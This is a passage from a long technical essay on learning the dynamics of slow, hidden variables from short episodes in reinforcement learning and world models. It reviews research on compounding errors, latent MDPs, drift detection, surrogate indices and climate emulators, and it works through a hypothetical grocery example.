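A successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, gives the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. In the two-state system with a switching probability of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the discounted number of visits to A is 91.7 starting from A and 8.3 starting from B. Suppose the learner has these numbers and is in A. If the system stays there, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 91.7, or about 91.8. If it switches to B, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 8.3, or about 9.2. There are 999 stays for every switch, so the targets average 91.7 and the prediction holds steady.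 If the learner started with other numbers, adjusting them towards the targets would gradually bring them to these values. The learner never needs two consecutive steps from the same run.

Most systems have too many states to keep a count for each. A gamma-model, introduced by Michael Janner, Igor Mordatch and Sergey Levine in 2020, is a network that generates examples of future states instead. With probability 1 − γ, the training target for a recorded step is the state just reached. Otherwise, the target is a state that the network generates from that state. With γ = 0.99, the network generates states that are 100 steps ahead on average, without a rollout.

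Errors still compound, but during training, when an error in the prediction for one state enters the targets for the states before it. If every target is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the predictions end up off by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99. Jiang points out that almost all methods that learn from single transitions, including many bootstrapped ones, have errors that grow at least in proportion to the number of steps that matter. For choosing a policy, the known error bounds for popular model-free methods grow with the square of that number, which is worse than the bound for model-based methods.

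Bootstrapping can't correct a slow rate that the data misrepresent, either. If the record happened to contain twice as many switches as it should, a successor representation fitted to it would converge to 85.8, the same value the one-step model gives. Its predictions also hold only for the policy it was trained to predict, so a shop that changed how it sets prices would need new predictions.

In principle, a bootstrapped prediction needs episodes of only a single step, as long as they cover the relevant states and the agent observes each state fully. The programmer also has to treat the end of an episode as an interruption, because if the learner assigns no value to anything after minute 60, its totals will cover an hour at most. Hidden variables do as much harm here as they do to a one-step model. Two moments with the same stock but different goodwill look identical to the grocery's program,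 so the learned prediction will be an average over both.

### Recent experiments

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how errors compound in nearly ideal conditions. They simulated rolling, spinning and colliding objects with no randomness and a fully recorded state, so a perfect one-step model would have stayed accurate indefinitely. They trained four kinds of network on randomly collected episodes, together with some standard games and robot tasks. Each network then received 10 real steps and predicted the next 90 from the actions alone.

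The best design depended on the task. MoSim, which predicts the state's rate of change, had a mean squared error of 0.6 on a spinning object, compared with 342 for a recurrent network of the kind used in the DreamerV3 agent. On the Atari game Pong, where things change abruptly, MoSim was the worst of the four designs.

Li and colleagues also plotted error against forecast length for three tasks. MoSim's errors started relatively low but grew exponentially. The other networks' errors changed less. The team suggested that this may be because their forecasts gradually stopped reflecting the starting state and reverted to general regularities. A flat error curve may therefore come from a forecast that was mediocre from the start. On the spinning task, errors fell towards the end, probably because the object came to rest.

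A year later, Li and colleagues, including most of the same team, tested direct prediction in *Beyond Myopic World Models*. They trained a network to predict only the observation after the last action, given a starting observation and up to 100 actions. They compared it on four simulated bodies with MoSim and with ADM, a network trained to predict at most three steps ahead. For the walking humanoid, with actions taken mostly from a skilled policy, the mean squared errors were as follows.

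| Steps ahead | Direct model (trained on up to 100 steps) | ADM (up to 3 steps) | MoSim (1 step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 28.5 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 49.5 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 20.4 |

The direct model wasn't more accurate in every case. For a simulated cheetah taking random actions, MoSim's error at 200 steps was 0.32, compared with 0.51 for the direct model. But with the skilled policy's actions, MoSim's rollouts diverged before 200 steps for every body except the humanoid.

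The team then retrained ADM on sequences of up to 100 steps without changing its design. On a rescaled measure, its error on the humanoid at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to the direct model's 0.27, but its error at one step rose from 0.14 to 0.34. Most of the improvement at long range therefore came from the length of the training sequences, which also reduced accuracy at short range. One-step training counts every transition equally, but some transitions affect the error at the end of a long forecast much more than others, with early mistakes mattering most where c is above 1, for instance.

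This experiment comes closest to tailcalled's claim that a model will struggle beyond the length of its training episodes. When Li and colleagues limited the direct model's training to 50 steps, its error rose sharply beyond 50. With a limit of 100, its error stayed fairly stable up to 200. So these models could sometimes predict to twice their training length, far short of the factor of two hundred that chemists reached by joining short runs of a protein. The comparison is a little unfair to direct prediction, because the chemists could start their runs wherever they wanted and chose a lag long enough for the hidden details to settle. Li and colleagues used deterministic simulations and measured only predictions, so their results don't show whether an agent would plan better with the direct model.

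Better predictions don't always lead to better plans. Singh (2026) found this in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* when he tried to reproduce published results for LeWorldModel, a system that converts images into short lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The task was to steer a dot around two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained versions, one of them released by LeWorldModel's developers. He measured one-step error on a scale where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves, and tested each version on the same 50 episodes for each kind of goal.

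| One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 (developers' version) | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Models with lower one-step error got the dot to near goals more often, but the model with the highest one-step error was by far the best for distant goals. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models sent the dot too far, so it finished farther from the goal, on average, than it did with random actions.

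These results are tentative, partly because Singh trained each of his own versions only once, and another run might have come out differently. The least accurate model also received one frame at a time while the others received three, and that difference could explain the result just as well as accuracy does. The distant goals were unusual too, because they came from recordings in which the dot had almost always failed to reach its target before time ran out. Singh suggests that a sharper model may lead the planner to choose extreme actions, but he didn't test this. The planner looked only 25 frames ahead before acting, even when the goal was 100 frames away, so the failures may come more from how it scored its plans than from errors compounding in the model.

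## What cannot be learned about a variable that stays fixed within each episode?

More data and a better network would reduce most of the errors that build up in a rollout. But if a variable stays fixed within every training episode, the data contain no examples of it changing, and more episodes of the same kind would not add any. What a program can still learn depends on whether the variable has the same value in all the episodes, differs between episodes, or changes very slightly within each one.

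### Rivals, rent and goodwill

The grocery's records contain a variable of each kind. The number of rivals is always zero, because the shop has been the only grocery in town since its records began. The landlord resets the rent every January, so it differs between years but never changes within an hour. Goodwill falls by about 0.04% an hour while the shop overcharges.

| Variable | Its effects | Its own movement | Its response to the shop's prices |
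|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | Not learnable | Only that changes are rare | Not learnable |
| Rent | Learnable | Which values occur, but not in what order | Not learnable |
| Goodwill | Learnable | Learnable with enough data | Learnable with even more data |

Every sales figure in the records reflects the lack of a rival, so the program can't compare sales with and without one. Its forecasts may be excellent until a rival opens, but it can't learn how much trade a rival would take, or whether high prices would attract one. It can learn that rivals don't appear often. If an event hasn't happened in T years, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its rate at 3/T a year, with 95% confidence. Five years without a rival are therefore compatible with one opening every 20 months on average.

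The program can compare hours from different years and learn that each extra pound of rent takes a pound off profit. Less direct effects are harder to learn, because the program never sets the rent. If rents were high in years when the town was busy, it might wrongly learn that high rents bring in customers. The hours aren't dated, so the program also can't learn whether rents have been rising or falling, or whether the landlord raises the rent after a profitable year, which a shopkeeper would want to know before deciding how much profit to take.

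### Two towns with identical records

A simplified version of goodwill shows that no algorithm can overcome this limit using the episodes alone. Suppose goodwill changes only overnight and is either high or low for the whole of the next day. When goodwill is high, the shop makes £40 an hour at its low price and £48 at its high price. When goodwill is low, it makes half as much at either price. During training, the program chooses each day's price by tossing a fair coin.

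The shop is in one of two towns. In Ashby, goodwill becomes high or low each night with equal probability, whatever the shop charged. In Barton, customers remember the price, so goodwill is always high the day after a low price and low the day after a high price.

On any given day of training, goodwill in Ashby is high with probability ½. The same is true in Barton, because a coin toss decided yesterday's price. A separate toss decides today's price, so it is independent of today's goodwill in both towns. Given the goodwill and the price, an hour's trade works the same way in both towns. Every possible one-hour episode e therefore has the same probability, p(e), in Ashby as in Barton.

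Now give the program n of these hours, one from every other day, in no particular order. Hours that are two days apart depend on different coin tosses, so they are independent, and the probability of the whole data set in either town is

p(e₁) × p(e₂) × … × p(eₙ)

An algorithm's conclusion depends only on its data and perhaps its own random numbers, so it reaches any given conclusion equally often in the two towns. If it answers "Barton" 70% of the time in Barton, it also answers "Barton" 70% of the time in Ashby. Someone who initially thinks Ashby is three times as likely as Barton should still think so after a million hours of data.

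Yet the best long-run policy is different in each town, as the average hourly profits show.

| Town | Low price every day | High price every day |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | £30 | £36 |
| Barton | £40 | £24 |

If the program settles on the high price, it loses £16 an hour in Barton compared with the low price. If it settles on the low price, it loses £6 an hour in Ashby.

Measuring goodwill wouldn't help, because even a perfect meter would read high in half the hours and low in the other half in both towns. The missing information is the connection between one day's price and the next day's goodwill, which a few two-day episodes would supply. In Barton, low goodwill would follow ten out of ten high-price days, a result that would occur in Ashby in only about one in a thousand sets of ten.

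Like the grocery's one-hour model, a one-step model trained on these hours would probably carry goodwill forward unchanged, which is wrong in both towns.

The proof requires the hours to be independent, and shuffling a complete record doesn't quite ensure that. If the program received one hour from each of 1,000 consecutive days in Barton, in any order, the numbers of low-goodwill days and high-price days would differ by at most one. In Ashby, they would typically differ by about twenty. An algorithm designed to compare these counts could tell the towns apart. Ordinary training of a world model scores each episode's predictions separately, so it doesn't reward the model for doing so.

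The same argument applies to other slow variables. For any world in which a variable changes only between episodes, we can construct a twin world in which the variable takes a new random value before every episode. Each value is as likely in the twin as it is at the start of an episode in the original. If the program carries no memory from one episode to the next, any single episode is equally likely in both worlds. Independent episodes therefore provide no way to tell the two worlds apart, even if the variable follows a strict pattern from episode to episode in the original.

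### What the standard definitions leave out

Theorists of reinforcement learning have studied the twin world in detail. They start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a set of states and actions together with rewards and transition probabilities that have the Markov property. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, consider a collection of M such processes that share the same states and actions. At the start of each episode, the environment picks process m with probability wₘ, doesn't tell the agent which one it picked, and keeps it until the episode ends. This is a latent MDP. (The same idea has appeared under at least five other names.)

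An agent that knows the M processes can work out which one it is probably in. It starts with the probabilities wₘ. After each step, it multiplies each process's probability by how likely that process was to produce what just happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the simplified shop, suppose the high price brings 30 sales an hour when goodwill is high and 15 when it is low. The program starts with a 50% probability that goodwill is high. This should rise to 87% if it makes ten sales in the first 20 minutes, and to more than 99% if it makes 30 in the hour. The next episode starts at 50% again because, by definition, the environment chooses a process anew for each episode.

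If the agent doesn't know the processes in advance, even learning their effects can take a great many episodes. Kwon and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes at least on the order of (SA)ᴹ episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and M the number of hidden processes. With ten states and two actions, that is about 400 episodes for two hidden processes and about 3.2 million for five. The number of episodes grows much more slowly with M if the processes behave differently enough for the agent to tell them apart and some further conditions hold.

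Very short episodes can hide a variable's effects completely. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, warn that it may be impossible to approximate the true models when every episode is short, and give a single transition as the extreme case. Suppose a shop's chance of a sale in any minute is 50% on half the days and 25% on the rest. In one-minute episodes, it looks exactly like a shop where the chance is always 37.5%. In two-minute episodes, sales occur in both minutes 15.6% of the time in the first shop and 14.1% in the second.

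Hallak and colleagues introduced the term contextual MDP for a family of processes in which a context, such as a website visitor's age or gender, determines which process applies. They argue against treating the context as part of the state, because the probability of moving between contexts is always zero, so the enlarged system would split into unconnected pieces. That is reasonable for a visitor's age during one visit. But the shop needs to find out whether and how goodwill changes, and a zero probability assumes that it doesn't.

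The hidden-parameter MDP replaces the list of processes with numbers that can take continuous values. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that swings bats of different lengths. The environment draws the hidden numbers at the start of each task and keeps them fixed until the next, so, in their words, "the hidden state has no dynamics". They also assume that the agent knows when it has a new bat.

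Within those limits, learning can work well. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris trained a model on a cart balancing a pole, using seven combinations of the pole's mass and length, and then gave it 50 observations from each of a wider range of poles. Its mean squared error in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity was about a sixth of that of a model that pooled the training data and ignored the differences between poles. It did no better at predicting changes in position and angle, which don't depend directly on the pole. So an agent can learn how a fixed variable affects the dynamics, and quickly estimate its value in a new episode, without any information about how it came to have that value.

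The definition of a contextual MDP can also leave open how contexts follow one another. Hallak and colleagues allow the environment to choose them "in a random, adversarial or any other fashion". *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) lets the agent see the context but also assumes nothing about the sequence. These definitions suit the goal of doing well in each episode as it comes, but they are less useful for forecasting next year's context.

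Later work added the missing rule for how the hidden parameter z changes between episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) keeps z fixed within each episode but adds a probability, p(zⁱ⁺¹ | zⁱ), for its value in the next one. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) lets the next value depend on all earlier values. Both rules could describe the weather but not Barton, because they don't include the agent's actions.

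In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023), the next episode's process depends on both the current process and everything the agent did in it. In the paper's example, a robot can do a daily job by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the reward for both on later days. If each day of running takes 1% off all later rewards, a robot that always runs will have earned less in total after 48 days than one that always walks. But running earns more on any single day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will keep choosing to run.

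People's trust in software can behave similarly. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) compares two policies for giving health advice to simulated users, one of which plans only two steps at a time. Trust reaches a high level under both policies, then declines under the two-step policy but stays high under the one that plans further ahead. Records that ended before the decline would show high trust under both.

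Researchers still usually hold the context fixed within each episode. Biedenkapp (2026) criticises this practice in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* and distinguishes contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity, from those that the agent's behaviour drives, such as a robot's battery level. He expects the imposed ones to stay nearly constant within an episode and the agent-driven ones to change smoothly. Goodwill fits neither description well, because the shop's own prices drive it but it takes months to respond. A robot's battery level is much easier to learn about, because it falls during the recording.

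In a simulator, an engineer can change the context during an episode. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) varied quantities such as the position of a walking robot's load within each training episode, following schedules written in advance. When the robot could observe the load's position, its typical score on a range of fixed loads was 151 after training with the best schedule, compared with 31 after training with the load fixed within each episode. Mráz and Biedenkapp present the schedules as a training aid, not as a model of how real loads shift. An engineer could also write a schedule for goodwill, but the program would then learn the engineer's guess about how goodwill changes in the town.

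### How much data a tiny drift requires

Real goodwill does move within the hour, which breaks the exact tie between the towns. In principle, the program can detect the movement if it has enough episodes. To see how many it needs, write the sales in minute t of episode i as

sales = aᵢ + b × t + noise

Here aᵢ is the unknown level of sales at the start of episode i, which may differ between episodes. The drift, b, is the same in all N episodes. The noise is independent from minute to minute, with variance σ².

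Because each episode has its own unknown level, comparing the average sales of two episodes provides no information about b. The program has to fit a straight line to each episode separately and average the slopes. The variance of one fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances between the observation times and their midpoint. For L observations one minute apart, that sum is (L³ − L)/12. Averaging N independent slopes divides the variance by N, so

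variance of the estimated drift = 12σ² / (N(L³ − L)) ≈ 12σ² / (NL³)

*Study of Astronomical and Geodetic Series using the Allan Variance* (2011) gives the single-series version of this formula for the uncertainty in a measuring station's velocity. One of the three factors of L comes from having more observations, and the other two come from spreading them over a longer time, since the same noise tilts a long line less than a short one.

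The total amount of data is NL, so the variance also equals 12σ²/(NL × L²). If the episodes are 100 times shorter, the same precision requires 10,000 times as much data, which means a million times as many episodes. Researchers who follow people over several years face a similar trade-off. According to *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, lengthening a study usually helps more than adding another round of measurements within the same period, because the benefit grows roughly with the square of the study's length.

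At 30 sales an hour, the grocery averages 0.5 sales a minute. If customers arrive independently, the variance of the number of sales in a minute is also 0.5. Steady overcharging lowers the sales rate by about 0.0000032 sales a minute, every minute. For the program to detect this drift, the standard error of its estimate should be at most half as large as the drift.

| Episode length | Episodes needed | Total trading time |
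|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.8 million | about 3,000 years |
| 1 day (10 hours) | 10,800 | about 30 years |
| 10 days (100 hours) | 11 | about 110 days |

A single continuous record of about 22 days would be enough. The earlier figure of 300,000 one-hour episodes is a minimum, because it was calculated as if the starting level were known and the noise only had to fall to the size of the effect.

Even 3,000 years is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes regularly within an hour. Suppose the shop tends to be slightly busier at closing time than when it opens. If the difference is just 0.4%, the upward slope in the average hour will roughly cancel the downward slope from goodwill. More episodes would only give a more precise estimate of the combined slope. Telling the program the time of day wouldn't let it separate the two slopes if it has to estimate both from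 hours with unrelated starting levels.

Doctors have seen this kind of bias in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually weakens the breathing muscles. In *Reliable monitoring of respiratory function with home spirometry*, patients measured their lung capacity at home, usually once a week. Readings often rose slightly in the first sessions, possibly because patients were getting better at the test, so trends fitted to the early months could slope in the wrong direction. The error fell substantially once monitoring had lasted longer than three months. Using weekly rather than monthly readings made much less difference.

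For the shop, the best remedy is to compare hours with high prices to hours with low prices. The daily pattern should be the same in both and cancel out, provided that the price doesn't alter the pattern within the hour. This comparison is also the only way to learn how goodwill responds to prices, rather than just how it is changing. But each group contains only half the data, and the difference between them includes the noise from both, so the comparison needs about four times as many episodes, or 43 million hours.

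The penalty for short episodes also depends on the kind of noise. *Study of Astronomical and Geodetic Series using the Allan Variance* gives formulas for two other kinds. In flicker noise, disturbances last for widely varying lengths of time, and the variance of one fitted slope shrinks roughly as 1/L² rather than 1/L³. Episodes 100 times shorter therefore need about 100 times as much data in total for the same precision. In a random walk, random changes are permanent and add up. The variance shrinks only as 1/L, so a fixed total amount of data gives about the same precision whatever the episode length.

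The 10,000-fold penalty applies here because the shop sees goodwill only through its sales, and within an hour the random arrival of customers hides everything else. A random walk would be a fair description if goodwill wandered unpredictably and the program could read it exactly, because each minute's change would then be separate evidence about the drift. Slower disturbances matter more in long records. A week of rain or a local holiday could easily produce a false trend over 22 days, so the shop should probably wait longer. *Metrology and 1/f noise* (2014) describes measurements in which averaging stops helping after about 2,000 readings, because flicker noise takes over.

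The limit in Ashby and Barton is absolute for a program that has only independent episodes and no other knowledge of the town. Dates, customer records or a written history of the shop could remove it, but more episodes of the same kind could not. A small drift can be detected with enough data, unless some other regular change within the hour masks it. In practice, needing too much data has much the same effect as an absolute limit. Suppose the shop overcharges for a whole year, its sales fall from 30 an hour to about seven, and somebody shuffles the 3,650 hours. The program could easily detect that some hours were much busier than others. But using the tiny slopes within the hours, it could correctly distinguish a fall from 30 to seven from a rise from seven to 30 only about 51% of the time.

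## Can comparing or linking episodes fill the gap?

An engineer who can't lengthen the grocery's episodes can still try to learn more from them by comparing hours in which goodwill or rent differed, keeping the hours in order, or combining a short experiment with older records that cover a longer period. These methods can work, but they rely on assumptions that the short episodes can't confirm.

### Sorting hours by a hidden variable

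Nobody labels the grocery's hours as high-goodwill or low-goodwill, so the program has to sort them before comparing them. It can do this only if the two kinds differ enough and each episode is long enough to show the difference.

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, calculated how long that is when the environment secretly picks one of M processes for each episode. Suppose any two processes differ by at least δ at every step, where δ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. To come within ε of the best possible policy without an enormous number of episodes, the agent needs episodes of roughly

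ln(M/ε) / δ²

steps, times a constant. This is about how long it takes to identify the hidden process with a probability of error of at most ε. The team also described an algorithm that works with episodes only slightly longer.

In the simplified shop, the high price brings a sale in about 50% of minutes when goodwill is high and 25% when it is low, so δ is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, the formula gives 85 minutes. If low goodwill reduced the chance of a sale only to 45%, which is roughly the effect of four weeks of steady overcharging, the formula would give about 2,100 minutes, or 35 hours.

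Much shorter records can be enough in principle. Gupta and colleagues proved that a mixture of Markov chains can be reconstructed perfectly from records of just three successive states, according to *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees* (2023). But their method has to estimate how often every possible sequence occurs. Kausik, Tan and Tewari note in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022) that with S states and A actions this means estimating S³A³ numbers (8,000 for ten states and two actions), and that the method has no guarantee for a limited amount of data.

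Their own method sorts whole episodes. It estimates how often each state follows each other state within an episode, measures the distance between every pair of episodes, and groups those that are close. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the processes, it needs M²S episodes, each lasting about M^1.5 times the mixing time. The mixing time is how long the visible state takes to stop depending on where it started while the hidden variable stays fixed. In the grocery, it depends on the stock and the queue rather than on goodwill, so it is probably hours or days instead of months. In a test with two processes on a simulated grid, the method sorted 96.6% of episodes correctly, compared with 73.2% for a common alternative.

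No method can sort processes whose differences never appear in the records. Kausik and colleagues assume that any two processes differ in at least one state and action that the records often contain, and *Markovletics* (2024) stresses how much sorting short records depends on this assumption. Even successful sorting doesn't show what the groups represent. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, an algorithm can use short blocks of experience to narrow a hidden context down to a set of descriptions that fit equally well. The program could learn that there are two kinds of hours without learning that the difference has to do with loyalty.

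### Differences between places and changes over time

Once the program has sorted the hours, it can measure the effect of goodwill by comparing the groups, provided nothing else that affects sales differs between them. If something does, the comparison is confounded, for example when rents happen to be high in busy years.

Ecologists often predict change over time by comparing places, a method called space-for-time substitution. For example, they forecast how a species will respond to a warmer climate by looking at how it grows in places that are already warm.

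Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, tested this on the ponderosa pine of western North America, which lives for 100 to 1,000 years. They measured the yearly growth rings of trees at 23 sites. They estimated the effect of temperature on growth from 1900 to 1982, when the climate was fairly stable, both by comparing sites and by comparing years at the same site. Trees grew faster at warmer sites but slower in warmer years.

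They then used each estimate to predict growth from 1982 to 2015, when the region was warming. The comparison between sites predicted faster growth, but the trees grew more slowly. Where the climate had warmed by more than about half a degree, predictions from the comparison between sites were negatively correlated with actual growth. The comparison between years predicted growth well. For rain and snow, the two estimates had the same sign, so comparing sites doesn't always get the direction of an effect wrong. But site averages alone could not have shown whether to trust the estimated effect of temperature or that of precipitation.

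Perret and colleagues suggest that such reversals can occur when each population has adapted to its local climate, or when warm and cool places also differ in soil or competition. Comparing years at one site avoids many of these differences, because the trees and the soil are the same. The pattern across sites may still describe the species after many generations of adaptation, but they consider it a poor guide over decades to centuries.

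A grocery chain could easily make the same mistake. If its shops in rich towns charge more and also have more loyal customers, a program that compares towns may learn that high prices create loyalty. The chain could make the comparison fair by tossing a coin to decide whether each shop charges high or low prices, since rich towns would then be as likely to get one as the other. But the test would take a year.

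### Keeping the episodes in order

Adding a date to each episode can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the grocery overcharges steadily and the engineer records the same hour every day. If the hours stay in order, 48 of them are enough to detect the fall in goodwill, compared with 10.8 million unconnected hours by the same standard. Using the same hour each day also removes the daily pattern that could hide the decline. But the engineer still has to wait 48 days, because the ordered hours are in effect one long record with gaps.

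Xie and colleagues built an agent, LILAC, that learns from the order of its episodes. After each episode, one network compresses the record into a short list of numbers, z, that describes the conditions. A second network uses z to predict the episode's states and rewards, which forces z to capture whatever was different about that episode. A third network predicts the next z from the earlier ones, and training penalizes the gap between this prediction and the z that the first network later infers. The policy uses the predicted z throughout the next episode.

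In one test, a simulated robot arm had 150 steps to reach an invisible target, which moved 0.5 radians around a circle between episodes. A standard algorithm that pooled all its experience settled on an average behaviour. Another estimated the conditions within each episode but had to start again in the next. LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than these and a third algorithm on all four tasks tested. Changing how fast the target moved made little difference to LILAC's performance.

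However, this target completes a circle in 12 or 13 episodes, so a few hundred episodes contain dozens of circles. The test shows that an agent can learn a pattern spanning many episodes, as long as the pattern repeats several times during training. It doesn't test a cycle longer than the whole training run. Xie and colleagues also concede that it may be unrealistic for conditions to change only between episodes.

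In Barton, where a high price today means low goodwill tomorrow, the method must take actions into account. Suppose the engineer has records in which a coin toss set each day's price, and wants to know what the shop would earn by charging the high price every day. Averaging over all the high-price days gives £36 an hour, because goodwill was high on half of them. But a shop that always charged the high price would also have charged it the day before. Averaging only over high-price days that followed another high-price day gives the correct figure, £24. In Ashby, where prices don't affect goodwill, both averages are £36.

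Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, uses a general form of this double correction. It gives more weight to episodes whose actions resemble the new policy's, rather than discarding episodes. The first weighting estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. The second corrects for the effect of the old policy's actions on the following episode. OPEN then fits a rule that predicts each episode's earnings from the previous episode's, and applies it repeatedly to forecast future earnings. Because the estimates of past earnings are noisy, an ordinary fit would make the link between episodes look too weak. OPEN reduces this bias by using earnings from even earlier episodes to filter out the noise.

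The method assumes what the team calls higher-order stationarity, meaning that conditions may change but the way they change stays the same. It also assumes that past earnings contain everything needed to predict how earnings will change under a given policy. This is the Markov property again, with whole episodes as the steps and earnings as the state. A grocery might violate this second assumption, because its earnings will recover from a drop caused by a week of rain but may not recover from one caused by a lack of goodwill. Using earnings from several past episodes would help if the two kinds of drop look different in those earnings.

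In a simulation of the robot that can walk or run, the recorded policy mostly walked. From 2,000 episodes of that policy, OPEN correctly predicted that a policy that ran more often would wear the robot out faster. OPEN was often much more accurate than the alternatives on this and three other simulated problems (a car with engine wear, diabetes treatment and air ambulances), but its errors were sometimes large when conditions changed quickly.

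It also needs records in which the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do. If the grocery tossed a coin for the price every minute instead of every day, a full hour at the high price would occur about once in a billion billion hours.

### Short experiments and long-term outcomes

Companies and medical researchers often need to estimate a treatment's long-term effect from a short experiment. A standard solution is the surrogate index, which Susan Athey and colleagues proposed. As *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes it, researchers first use historical data to learn to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term measurements. They then take the same measurements in the experiment and use them to predict the long-term outcome for the treated and untreated groups. The difference between the two predictions is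 the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work. First, the experiment must assign the treatment without confounding, which a coin toss ensures. Second, the short-term measurements, together with what researchers knew about people beforehand, must capture everything about the treatment that matters for the long-term outcome, a condition called surrogacy. Third, the link between the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

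Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Measuring more things in the short term makes it more plausible, but it can still fail if something unmeasured, such as a customer's income, affects both the short-term and long-term outcomes. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) tries to solve this problem by using the order of several short-term outcomes.

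The method has passed at least one direct check. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the surrogate index with customers' actual revenue after waiting 18 months. With more than one month of data, the two estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable. But choosing treatments only to increase revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. So the short-term data were informative about the long run only when combined with the historical link between short-term and long-term outcomes.

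Companies sometimes skip that link. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the simplest version, which uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. In Barton, this estimate would have the wrong sign. In the coin-toss records, a high price raised the same day's profit by £6 an hour on average, but charging it every day lowers profit by £16.

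The surrogate index can also give very inaccurate estimates when treatment continues after the experiment ends. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) argues that surrogacy can't reasonably hold for treatments such as a medicine that patients take regularly, because each further dose affects the outcome directly.

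Suppose the grocery uses loyalty cards to class each customer as loyal or lapsed. At the low price, 2% of loyal customers lapse each week and 2% of lapsed customers return, so half are loyal in the long run. At the high price, 5% lapse and 1% return, so one week at that price lowers the loyal share from 50% to 48%. The shop's old records all come from years of low prices. In those records, a customer who is loyal at the end of a week is 12.5 percentage points more likely to be loyal 51 weeks later than a lapsed customer. The surrogate index therefore predicts that the loyal share will be 0.25 points lower after a year. That is correct if the price goes back down after the first week, but if it stays high, the loyal share falls to 18%, a drop of 32 points.

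Tran and colleagues treat such cases as offline reinforcement learning, which means learning about a policy from existing data. In the example, a week's experiment at the high price provides the 5% and 1% rates, and applying them 52 times gives the right answer. They use doubly robust estimators, which combine a prediction of long-term reward with a reweighting of the data. With enough data, these estimators are typically accurate if either the prediction or the reweighting is right.

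The loyalty-card calculation doesn't need year-long records, because each customer is in effect a separate episode and the shop has customers at every level of loyalty at once. But the cards have to measure the slow variable, since the shop couldn't do the calculation from total sales alone. The rates must also stay the same all year, which they wouldn't if the customers who lapsed in spring were simply the ones most sensitive to prices.

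### Climate emulators

Climate emulators are probably the best-developed example of models trained on short steps and run for a very long time. They use supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. Training compares the emulator's prediction with the known next state of the atmosphere, with no rewards and no agent choosing actions. But the same question applies of whether training on short steps can produce an accurate long run.

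ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts the atmosphere in six-hour steps. Some versions are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, and others on the output of SHiELD, a physics-based model that runs roughly a hundred times slower than ACE2. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report that two of the versions trained on SHiELD were scored on only two steps, or 12 hours, at a time during training. One of these, ACE2-SOM, can run stably for 1,000 simulated years, about 730,000 times as long.

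This is possible because the training data span 120 simulated years, so the 12-hour samples cover every season and several different climates, and because the emulator doesn't have to learn how the slowest variables change. Engineers supply the carbon dioxide level and the extent of sea ice as inputs, and in many runs the sea surface temperature too. The atmosphere by itself stops depending on its starting state fairly quickly.

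ACE2-SOM lets the ocean temperature change by connecting the emulator to a slab ocean, a simple model of a layer of water that warms or cools according to the heat flowing into it. The emulator predicts the heat flow at each step, and a physical equation adds it up. A model trained on periods of hours can therefore produce a slow change over years, because each step contains the rate at which the ocean gains heat.

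Stability is weaker evidence than it sounds. The outside conditions in the 1,000-year runs repeated every year, so the runs didn't test whether the model could predict climate change. Stability also isn't guaranteed. Clark and colleagues trained a newer version on rollouts of up to five days and ran it for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, after about 740,000 steps, the winds in the stratosphere fluctuated and its water almost disappeared within a year. The air near the ground then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years. Neither a five-day rollout nor a 500-year one would have revealed the problem, and the team doesn't yet know what caused it.

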